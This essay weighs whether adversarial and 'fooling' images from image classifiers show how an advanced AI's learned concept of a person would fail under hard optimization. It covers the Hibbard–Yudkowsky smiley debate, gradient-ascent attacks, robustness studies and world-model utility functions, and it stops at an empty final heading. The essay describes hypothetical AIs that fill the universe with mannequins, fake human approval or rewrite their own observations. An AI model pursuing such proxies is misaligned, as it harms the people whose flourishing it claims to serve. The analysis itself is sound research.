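# Do failures of image classifiers show how an AI's concepts of "person" and "flourishing" would behave under optimization?

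## The argument from image classifiers to AI values

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a set of labels, such as "face", "cat" or "school bus". Engineers train it on labeled photographs, and its top label for similar new photographs is usually the one a person would give. Researchers can also start from an image, often random noise, and adjust the pixels step by step to make the score for "face" as high as they can. The resulting image often looks nothing like a face.

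Some writers on AI risk take this as evidence about AI values. Suppose that an AI far more capable than people comes out of training with some preference about humans, such as that they exist and flourish. It would have learned what a person is from data, much as the classifier learned faces. If it then looked for the arrangement of matter that best fits what it learned, it might settle on something that differs from a person as much as the classifier's top-scoring picture differs from a face. Critics answer that a capable agent's concept of a person differs in kind from a classifier's label, and that agents use their concepts differently. The dispute began more than twenty years ago, before the deep neural networks that now supply most of its evidence.

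### Labels and concepts

A face classifier only has to turn a grid of pixels into a number. It doesn't have to predict what the person in the image will do next.

An agent that acts in the world has to answer that kind of question all the time. To do so, it needs a world model, which represents the state of the world and predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought this was most of what intelligence is. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), his post to a mailing list on advanced AI, describes a simulation of the world that an agent uses to predict the long-run effects of its behavior on the things it values.

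In such an agent, a concept is a variable or pattern in the world model that represents a kind of thing and that the agent uses to make predictions. The essay *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* gives the example of "bleggs", a made-up category of blue, egg-shaped objects. Asking whether something is a blegg may be a short way of asking which bin it goes in, or whether it will glow in the dark. The concept of a person is used in the same way, but for many more predictions. Once an agent classifies something as a person, it can expect that thing to need water and to remember yesterday's conversation.

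The classifier's label and the agent's concept each have an extension, which is everything that would count as an instance, including cases that never came up in training. The face classifier's extension is a set of pixel grids, most of which no camera will ever record. The extension of the agent's concept of a person is a set of possible arrangements of matter, some of which nobody yet has the technology to build. The whole dispute is about the cases in each extension that training didn't cover.

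### Hibbard's smiles

The argument began with a proposal for making AI safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) distrusted rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought a super-intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer would. He wanted machines whose basic emotion was love for all humans. He proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Human happiness would reinforce a machine's behavior, and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, warning that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die.

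Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the recipe was fatal for another reason. In May 2003 he wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI just as well as happy people, and that the AI would seem to work until it was able to make them. Hibbard replied that this described a stimulus-response loop, which has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness or drug addiction. He used himself as an example, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice motivated him, but that his model of the world had never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

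Later versions of the example replaced the mannequins with smiley-faces. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether Hibbard's AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them. Hibbard had seen a draft of the chapter two years earlier and found the idea absurd. He complained in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

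Yudkowsky's answer to this, in a June 2006 message titled *Re: Two draft papers*, is the best point in the exchange. He pointed out that telling two things apart is trivial. A molecular smiley and a smiling human give different strings of ones and zeros, and any program can check whether two strings are equal. Classifying them, however, means sorting them into instances and non-instances as people would, which requires information the pictures don't contain. A superintelligence could certainly tell the two apart, but being more intelligent wouldn't ensure that it drew the line where Hibbard wanted.

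He later quantified this point in *Magical Categories*, an essay on Read the Sequences. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept over those images labels each one "in" or "out", which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labeled example halves the number of remaining concepts, so a trainer would have to label every possible image to narrow the concepts down to one by examples alone. Since nobody can do that, learning also depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways and not in others. An AI trained on smiles, frowns, cats and boats could classify its first molecular smiley-face either way without contradicting any label.

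The essay also retells a story in which researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network classified all the held-out test photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky admits that he never found an original source, so the story is very weak evidence. The counting argument does not depend on it, but that argument is also weaker than it looks. It shows that labels alone do not determine which things a concept covers. This is as true of children as of machines, and the argument leaves open how far a machine's bias would differ from a human one.

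Hibbard disputed this point three days after Yudkowsky's message. He wrote that people agree about classifications widely enough to know what each other mean, and agree almost unanimously on what counts as human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforced its learning. By then he had already given up hard-wired recognition. Hibbard (2006) quoted a design from his own later work in which one set of processes keeps learning to recognize humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from humans, while another set learns how to act, rewarded by human happiness.

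Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem up a level, because the AI would now need easily made substitutes for agreement instead of smiles: a horde of things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because "hydrogen atoms are easy to make". Yudkowsky (2006) had already argued that continued learning would not catch the mistake in time. While the AI is too weak to make molecular smileys, nobody can label one "not a smile", and once it can make them, the programmers' frowns have little effect. He still told the story this way to general readers in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015).

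Hibbard was surely right that a capable AI would learn what people mean by "human", if only because it would have to predict what they say and do. But he did not show that the AI's values would be based on this well-informed concept. They might still be based on a cruder one formed earlier in training. Yudkowsky also mixed in a case that does not involve distorted concepts. He wrote that even if an AI's idea of a smile matched Hibbard's on every possible face, it would still tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies. This is an objection to choosing smiles as the goal, and the behavior of classifiers is not evidence for or against it.

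### Grace's faces

By 2022 neural networks could produce convincing portraits of people who do not exist. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used this against Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He had argued that if one component were missing, such as the dislike of boredom, the best possible future might turn into one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that one could just as well call faces fragile, because a face with no nose hardly looks like a face. Yet trained networks do not leave out the nose, and almost none of the portraits on the website thispersondoesnotexist.com are visibly malformed. She showed eight unselected examples and acknowledged that she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory can leave out the dislike of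 boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory can leave out the nose. Learning from large amounts of data produces other, mostly smaller errors.

Grace argued more broadly that the gap between an AI's values and human values need not be zero for things to go well, since humans also differ among themselves, and that more data makes the gap smaller. She thought that if an AI learned her values as well as networks learn faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does. She made an exception for an AI that merely pretends to share its trainers' values, where the gap could be any size. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel similarly argued that machine learning already produces nuanced behavior that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognizing faces or flying helicopters, and he questioned why human preferences would be out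 of reach.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, addressed the faces in one line of a short Twitter reply, writing that he would be impressed once the image that supposedly looks most like a face looked human. When a colleague asked what he meant, he explained that an AI can of course work out what a face is, but that the most face-like thing possible, by the AI's own measure, is not much like a human face. He called this one objection among many. Other researchers questioned it immediately. Some did so because networks that generate faces behave differently from networks that evaluate them, while Alex Turner doubted that agents choose plans by maximizing their own concepts at all.

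### The argument in steps

A tweet is not much to go on. With the missing steps filled in, the argument comes to this:

1. A powerful AI inherits from its training at least some preference about humans, for instance that flourishing people exist.
2. The preference works through a concept the AI has learned, such as "person".
3. The AI searches hard among the futures it could bring about, and finds the one that this concept scores highest.
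4. When researchers search an image classifier hard for its highest-scoring input, they tend to get something that no human would accept as an instance.
5. A learned concept of a person is like the classifier in this respect.
6. So the "people" in the future that the AI prefers would be nothing that humans would accept as people.

Premise 4 rests on experiments with images, and premise 5 extends that evidence from classifiers to values. The argument for premise 5 is that a classifier's label and an AI's concept are both learned from finite data, which leaves open most of what they apply to. The argument against it is that the concept of a person also has to support predictions, and those predictions would fail if a pile of molecules scored as a person but didn't behave like one. Premise 3 also borrows from the classifier experiments, though less obviously. Researchers produced the strange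 pictures by searching for them with a procedure built for the purpose. An AI would have to run the same kind of search against its own concept, which is a claim about how agents use concepts, regardless of the concepts' internal structure.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not need all six steps. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt even the first premise and grant it only for the sake of argument. They suppose that "free people getting what they want" is among the countless things an AI cares about, and that the AI sets aside a tiny share of the universe for it, perhaps a millionth or only a billionth. They still expect a bad result, because the phrase has many readings and because the AI's other preferences would interfere with this one, much as people who want to preserve nature might,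 if they could, edit out the parasites that eat animals alive. Neither reason depends on classifiers, so rejecting premise 5 removes only one of the supports for their conclusion.

### Highest, cheapest, typical

"What the AI thinks a person is" could mean at least three different things, though people on both sides tend to talk about it as one. Let *s(x)* be the score that a concept gives to *x*, where *x* is an image or a state of the world, and let *x* count as an instance of the concept when *s(x)* reaches some threshold *t*.

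- The concept maximum is the *x* with the highest *s(x)*. When people would not accept it as an instance, it is a degenerate maximum.
- The cheapest satisfier is the *x* that costs least, in matter, energy or effort, among all those with *s(x)* ≥ *t*.
- A typical instance is an *x* drawn at random from the instances that ordinarily turn up, in the training data or in daily life.

For a face classifier, a typical instance is a holiday snapshot. The image that scores highest may be a texture that nobody would call a face, and two dots and a curve might be enough to pass the threshold. For an agent's concept of a person, a typical instance is an ordinary human being, and nobody knows what the highest-scoring instance would look like. The instance that takes the fewest resources might be Yudkowsky's mannequin, or it might be a real human whom the AI keeps alive with as little as possible.

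Which of these an AI would make depends on the form of its preference. If it cares how well something fits the concept, it has a reason to seek the maximum. If it cares how many instances there are, and has a fixed amount *B* of resources, it can make *B/c* copies of something that takes *c* each, so it has a reason to look for whatever takes the least. This is why the mannequins and the smileys are tiny, and the hydrogen atoms are another example of this second preference. The remark by Yudkowsky and Soares that flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem also concerns this preference. An AI that uses only a billionth of its resources on humans has even more reason to use as little as possible on each instance.

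Soares's classifier evidence is about which examples score highest on a concept. It has little to do with how many resources an example takes to make, because a researcher needs the same resources to make any image of a given size. A concept's highest-scoring example could be a healthy, talkative adult, and the concept could still accept something dreadful that takes few resources to make and only just passes the threshold. The old Hibbard debate offers the counting argument and some vivid stories about such low-resource examples, but no experiments.

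Grace's portraits show typical faces. They are good evidence that networks can learn what faces are ordinarily like without leaving out anything important, which was her point against fragility. This doesn't contradict Soares's evidence, because a network can accurately learn what ordinary faces look like and still give its highest score to a texture.

Hibbard's claim was the most ambitious of these because it covered everything the AI's concept of a human applies to. If that concept agreed with the human consensus everywhere, including on things nobody has ever built, then the thing that scored highest on it and the thing that satisfied it with the fewest resources would both be humans, because the concept accepts both by definition. But his evidence was that people agree about the things they meet, and that face recognition systems could pick out individuals in surveillance video. These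 ordinary cases are weak evidence about rare mistakes. If a concept is wrong about one in a trillion of the things it accepts, someone who samples those things at random will almost never find an error, but a search for the highest score or the fewest resources may lead straight to one.

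## How searching an image classifier produces unrecognizable images

Researchers usually look for a classifier's high-scoring images by gradient ascent, a search that fits in about a dozen lines of code. Take a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, and write *p(c|x)* for the probability it assigns to class *c*, such as "cat", when its input is the image *x*. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A picture 32 pixels on a side has 3,072 of them. The search goes as follows:

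1. Fill in all 3,072 values at random. The result looks like television static.
2. For each value, work out how fast log *p(c|x)* would rise if that value rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, and the method that computes weight changes during training also gives the whole list in one pass.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so that the result is still a picture.
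5. Check *p(c|x)*. If it is still below some target, such as 0.9, go back to step 2.

The logarithm keeps the slopes large enough to use at the start, when the probability of "cat" may be close to zero. The loop uses no information about cats, or anything else, from outside the network.

The search stops as soon as the image passes the target, so it returns an image that the classifier confidently accepts but that may not be the highest-scoring one. This distinction matters less at scores like 99.99%, because a probability can't exceed 1 and a great many different images can score almost as high as the concept maximum. The one a researcher sees depends on where the search starts and how it moves.

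An adversarial example starts from a real photograph that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker may change each pixel value only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 of the full range. An altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but the classifier now labels it a cat. Such examples show that a classifier makes mistakes very close to real photographs. A search that starts from static can go anywhere in the space of images, so it is more like an AI's search through all possible arrangements of matter for the best "person".

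### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier with two classes, "cat" and "not cat", is simple enough to work out by hand. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

*z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b*

The odds of "cat" are then *e^z*. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels on a side, which makes 150,528 values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Now change every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change pushes the score the same way, so *z* rises by

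150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

and the odds grow by a factor of *e*^5.9, or roughly 365. If the classifier gave the picture a 1% chance of being a cat before, it now gives it about 79%, though no pixel has visibly changed.

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If a coin flip decided whether each value went up or down, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.015, which changes the odds by about 1.5%. Someone who tested this classifier on slightly noisy photographs would conclude that it was very stable.

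*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. If each of *n* values changes by ε and the average weight size is *m*, the score moves by ε*mn*. The effect on the score therefore grows with *n*, even though the change to each pixel stays the same.

By the same arithmetic, a linear classifier's concept maximum is the image with every value at 1 where the weight is positive and at 0 where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this pattern of signs for a small classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of only 1.6%. Despite that accuracy, a person would not readily connect the pattern with either digit.

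Deep networks are not linear, so the example explains only part of their behavior. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version lay in different regions where the network behaves linearly, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The example still shows why a search that chooses thousands of small changes together can change a classifier's output in ways that random noise can't.

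### Fooling images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the first adversarial examples in deep networks. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label they had chosen, and succeeded with every picture on every network they studied. One set of barely altered photographs was classified entirely as "ostrich". Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had a different design or had been trained on entirely different pictures. One network still classified handwritten digits correctly 51% of the time under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but faint, targeted changes reduced its accuracy to 0%.

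In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images without starting from a real photograph. Their main method imitated evolution by randomly altering the best-scoring image so far for each class and keeping the altered version if it scored higher. Within 50 generations, this produced static that a digit classifier labeled as a digit with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of changes to individual pixels, the median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. Images generated from formulas that favor symmetry and repetition reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that these images would be recognizable, since visitors to a website had bred recognizable pictures from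 the same kind of formula, but most were not.

They also ran gradient ascent on the ImageNet network until its confidence reached 99.99%, and the resulting images were again mostly unrecognizable. This experiment comes closer than their others to a search for the concept maximum.

The images still had some features of the objects they were mistaken for. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated the same element, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell a little. They reasoned that a classifier only has to learn what separates one class from the others, so a search that has found the red stitching gains nothing by making the ball round. They expected a generative model, which also learns how likely an image is to occur, to be harder to fool.

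Labeling the fooling images as such and training again made no difference with the digits, even after 15 rounds. With ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the new network had mainly learned to recognize pictures made from formulas. It also gave the "fooling" label to 45 of 70 pictures from the breeding website, including ones that people could recognize. Retraining was therefore decent protection against one kind of search, but this result is little evidence that it would protect against another. Averaging the scores of three different networks didn't solve the problem either. Evolution still found images for 231 classes with at least 90% average confidence.

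### Clues that people can't see

People can see the red stitching once they know the label, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs also contain useful clues that people can't see. They defined a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if, on average over the data, the number correlates with the correct label. It is robust if the number still correlates with the label after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed. A fragile feature (their term is "non-robust") is useful on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation.

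To show that such features exist, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier would give it a different, randomly chosen label, then relabeled the picture to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs labeled as trucks and frogs labeled as ships. Yet a new classifier trained on these pictures got 63.3% right when tested on normal, correctly labeled ones, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

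A little visible information may have leaked into that experiment, so the second version matters more. In that version, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible features would consistently mislabel normal pictures. The classifier still got 43.7% of them right. It could only have learned this from the faint alterations, so they must contain information about real photographs.

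This limits how far Grace can answer Soares's problem by appealing to more data. Fragile features would still predict the labels in a million more photographs of the same kind, so a classifier that used them would do better on the next photograph, but its highest-scoring image could stay as strange as before.

Some adversarial examples have other causes, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. But some of the apparent noise contains shapes that people can recognize, such as a frog. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that these shapes appear when the alterations computed from many networks are averaged, because the peculiarities of each network tend to cancel out.

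### How much of image space counts as a cat

These experiments show that unrecognizable high-scoring images exist, but not how common they are. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure this. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that it assigns to the class with high confidence:

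*PM = { x in [0,1]^D : p(c|x) > 0.9 }*

Here *D* is the number of values in the image. The perceptual manifold is the part of the label's extension where the network is confident. They sampled it by repeating the five-step search above from new static each time, and collected up to a million samples.

They then estimated the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread out in. If the variances along the independent directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it equals (Σλ)² / Σλ². When *k* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, it equals *k*. The two-nearest-neighbor estimate measures how many independent ways there are to move within the set. It divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbor by its distance to its nearest, a ratio that is nearly always close to 1 in a high-dimensional set. The two measures can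 differ. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper spreads out in three directions, but an ant on it can move in only two. The neighbor estimate is too low without an enormous number of samples, so its values for networks are lower bounds.

| Network and image size | Values per image | Accepted images: participation ratio | Accepted images: neighbor estimate | Photographs: participation ratio | Photographs: neighbor estimate |
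|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – | about 20 | – |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 | 10–11 | 21–23 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text, so it has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the lists measures how well they match. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague phrase such as "an image of a cat", and plain static scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6, about twice as high as the photographs, and the images they found looked like static. This result is better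 evidence for Soares's point than the 90% threshold, which ordinary photographs also pass.

They also gave CLIP the phrase "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". No photograph matches it, but the search found images for it, as it did for "a photo of a bedroom". The dimension of its accepted set was statistically indistinguishable from the dimensions of the sets for real phrases.

The table makes the gap between networks and people look larger than the study can show. The photograph columns leave out other images that people would accept as a cat, such as a drawing or a photograph with static laid over it, and nobody measured the dimension of that larger set. The search also starts from static, which already spreads evenly in every direction. An ordinary classifier accepts the image after very small changes, so the samples keep most of their original spread. The participation ratio of 3,060 mostly reflects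 the remarkable fact that almost any random image is a tiny change away from one the network labels "cat".

Salvatore and colleagues infer the "exponential" in their title from the difference in dimension. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension (a cube with sides of length 2 has a volume of 2^*d* in *d* dimensions), so they conclude that networks accept exponentially many images that people would reject. They did not measure the volumes.

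They also used geometry to explain adversarial examples. In a simplified model, the accepted set is an ellipsoid of dimension *d* placed randomly in image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about (*D* − *d*)/6, plus a term that disappears if the ellipsoid is wide enough. Each missing dimension adds 1/6 because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For images with 3,072 values, the squared distance drops from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. If real networks behave like this, those with high-dimensional sets should be easy to attack, since every picture is close to the accepted set of a wrong class.

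This gave them predictions to test on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to more than 70%. As predicted, the networks that resisted attack better had accepted sets of lower dimension, and the search had to travel farther from static to reach those sets, with the squared distance rising from near zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. But even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs.

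These correlations are partly to be expected. In a robust network, small changes to an image don't move it into another class, so static must change more to get there. Samples that change more also lose more of their initial spread. Salvatore and colleagues did not test whether low dimension causes robustness, which would require training a network directly for low dimension and checking whether it became robust.

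For the argument about AI values, the sample images are more informative than the dimensions. On a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the samples for all ten classes looked like noise. On one with 60%, the dog and the horse were recognizable, with participation ratios of 307 and 289. On one with 71%, the horse, the dog and the deer were recognizable, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80, but the other seven classes still looked like noise. On ImageNet, the lower-dimensional classes of the robust networks gave recognizable textures and parts of objects. So the same search sometimes returns something a person would accept when it is run on a better classifier.

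### Changing the classifier

The robust networks in that study got their robustness from adversarial training. At each step, the engineers find the small change to a picture that makes the network's answer most wrong, then train the network on the altered picture with its correct label. In symbols, they minimize the average of max L(*x* + δ, *y*), where *x* is the original picture, *y* is its correct label, the maximum is over all small changes δ, and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. Learning fragile features then no longer helps the network, because a small change can reverse them.

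Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, showed how much adversarial training can change the result of a search. They trained a network of ordinary design this way, then used gradient ascent to raise its score for a chosen class. The images were varied and mostly realistic. The same procedure could turn horses into zebras, fill in missing parts of photographs and convert rough sketches into animals. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, much worse than ordinary ones, so high-scoring images can be recognizable even when the classifier isn't especially good at labeling photographs.

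Santurkar and colleagues reported two standard measures of image quality, which disagree. On the Inception Score, which is higher when another network labels the images confidently, their ImageNet pictures scored 259 and BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, where a lower number means a closer resemblance to real photographs, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. They noted that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which may also fool the network used for the Inception Score. The Fréchet Inception Distance is therefore probably the fairer measure.

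They also started each search from a random image drawn from the average and typical variation of the real pictures in that class, rather than from plain static. A search for "deer" thus began with roughly the colors and layout of a deer photograph, and it had to stay within a fixed distance of that starting image. Salvatore and colleagues did not give their search this help, which may partly explain why they got noise for most classes, using networks that had also been through adversarial training.

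### Changing the search

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP to produce recognizable images of volcanoes, city streets and flags without training it further. They built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of color through coarse grids up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together instead of adjusting the pixels directly. A change to a coarse layer affects a large area, so the search tends to settle broad shapes and colors along with the details. At every step they also made 32 versions of the picture, each randomly shifted and with added noise, and averaged the results over these versions and three CLIP models.

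Fort and Whitaker compared the parts of the method. Plain pixel search gave the usual noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent picture. The images looked natural only when the layers were added too, and the layers were not enough without the shifts and noise. They often also had to steer the search away from text, because otherwise the words of the prompt appeared in the picture. Quality varied from run to run, some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker have no full theory of why the method works.

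Stanislav Fort also co-wrote the perceptual-manifold study, and both papers used CLIP networks of the same design. Searching for a phrase produced static in one paper and a picture of the thing in the other, so the static doesn't show that CLIP hasn't learned what a volcano looks like. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the layered method because plain pixel search can find quirks of one model and produce images that other models don't recognize.

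CLIP still gives the static its high score, and the layered search could in principle end up there, since the finest layer alone can represent practically any image. The search just tends to reach other images first. The score alone gives no reason to prefer the volcano. Nguyen and colleagues saw a hint of this trade-off in 2014, when a penalty on extreme pixel values made their images more recognizable but slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. Fort and Whitaker also changed what the search maximizes. Their random shifts and added noise replace the original score with an average over many altered copies, and a fragile pattern that depends on exact pixel positions does worse on that average.

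### How robust the best classifiers are now

If robust classifiers have more sensible high-scoring images, it matters how far robustness has come. The usual yardstick is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of strong attacks on each network and counts how many test pictures it still labels correctly. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, set records on three collections by taking the best existing networks and damping small variations in their internal signals. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still has these networks at the top, and compares them with the best classifiers that had no adversarial training:

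| Collection | Largest change to each value | Robust record: accuracy under attack | Same network: accuracy on normal pictures | Best ordinary classifier: accuracy on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into 100 classes. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the records may understate what is now possible. More than ten years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper, an attacker can still fool the best listed network on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pictures by changing each pixel value by about 3%.

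Even people probably can't get a perfect score. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack. People did about 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals, and 727 of the attacked versions were so altered that the researchers counted them as invalid. They estimate human accuracy under attack at about 90%, close to the ceiling they predict for networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists their best network, rather than the one from Amini and colleagues, as first on CIFAR-10. The best networks are therefore about 15 points short of people on CIFAR-10.

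All of these scores come from attacks that make small changes to real test pictures. None of the attacks starts from static, so a network could match people on every score and still label some image of static a cat with full confidence.

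## What a concept in a world model has that a classifier's label lacks

An image classifier computes its score from pixels alone, so anything that produces the right pixels gets the score. An agent with a world model can respond to the same pixels differently, depending on what it thinks caused them. A simple world model has three parts:

- The hidden state *s* is everything about the world that matters for the agent's predictions, including things out of its sight.
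- The transition rule *p(s′|s, a)* gives the probability that the next state will be *s′* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.
- The observation rule *p(o|s)* gives the probability that the agent's sensors will report *o* when the state is *s*.

The agent never sees *s* directly. It keeps a probability *b(s)* for each possible state, and after every action and observation it updates them:

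*b′(s′) ∝ p(o|s′) × Σ p(s′|s, a) b(s)*

The sum over the earlier states *s* predicts the new state *s′* from what the agent believed and did. The factor *p(o|s′)* then gives more weight to states that make the sensor reading *o* more likely. A world-model concept is a function of the state *s*, whereas a classifier's label is a function of *o*.

### Preferring the moon to a picture of it

A preference can likewise apply to observations, *U(o)*, or to the state that the agent infers, *U(s)*. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the brain, illustrates the difference in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loves the moon would not respond by making himself believe that "the moon" is a circle of white paper taped to his ceiling.

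Suppose that he has two plans, with these invented odds:

| Plan | Chance that the moon survives | Chance of seeing a white disc tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Fight the supervillain | 60% | 30% |
| Tape up the paper | 0% | 99% |

If an agent's utility function is defined over observations, with *U(o)* = 1 for seeing a white disc, the agent can tape up a paper disc and look at that. If the function is defined over world states, with *U(s)* = 1 for a state that contains a moon, the agent fights to protect the moon when it is threatened, because a paper disc would not replace it.

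The paper disc wouldn't convince the second agent afterwards, either. Once the agent has taped the disc to the ceiling, its transition rule predicts that the disc will be there, and the disc looks the same whether or not the moon still exists. In the update, *p(o|s′)* is equal for the states with a moon and the states without one, so seeing the disc doesn't make a moon any more probable. To believe that the disc is the moon, the agent would have to alter its own model. Byrnes replies that this would take a plan, and that the agent would judge the plan by its present values, under which a piece of paper doesn't count as the moon.

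Hibbard later worked on a formal version of this problem. Ring and Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can always get 1 with the box but averages *r* without it. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability *P*, using it is worth at least *P* per step, and ignoring it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). Using the box is therefore better once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 83% for *r* = 0.8. An agent that explores can become more certain than that.

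In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposed that an agent compute utility in two steps. The agent first finds the program that best explains its whole history of actions and observations, with a preference for shorter programs. It then rates the hidden states the program may have gone through, weighting each by its probability. Hibbard gave the example of his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were regardless of what he could sense. He supported the proposal with two worked examples but did not prove it for agents in general. He kept to it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

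Hibbard pointed out a problem with his approach. The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its world model, so they can't know which part of the model will represent a person. He suggested giving the agent descriptions, such as text, pictures and sounds, to match against the structures it learns. The match may fail, and the matching procedure, like a classifier, has to generalize from examples. But matching is easier than classification because the procedure only has to choose among structures the model already contains.

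An agent whose preferences are about the states it infers won't choose substitutes that work by fooling its sensors, as long as its model is accurate. If the model has errors, a planner can exploit them. But the agent could still build Yudkowsky's mannequins, because its concept of a person might accept them even if it were right about every molecule in them.

### Attaching value to "human flourishing"

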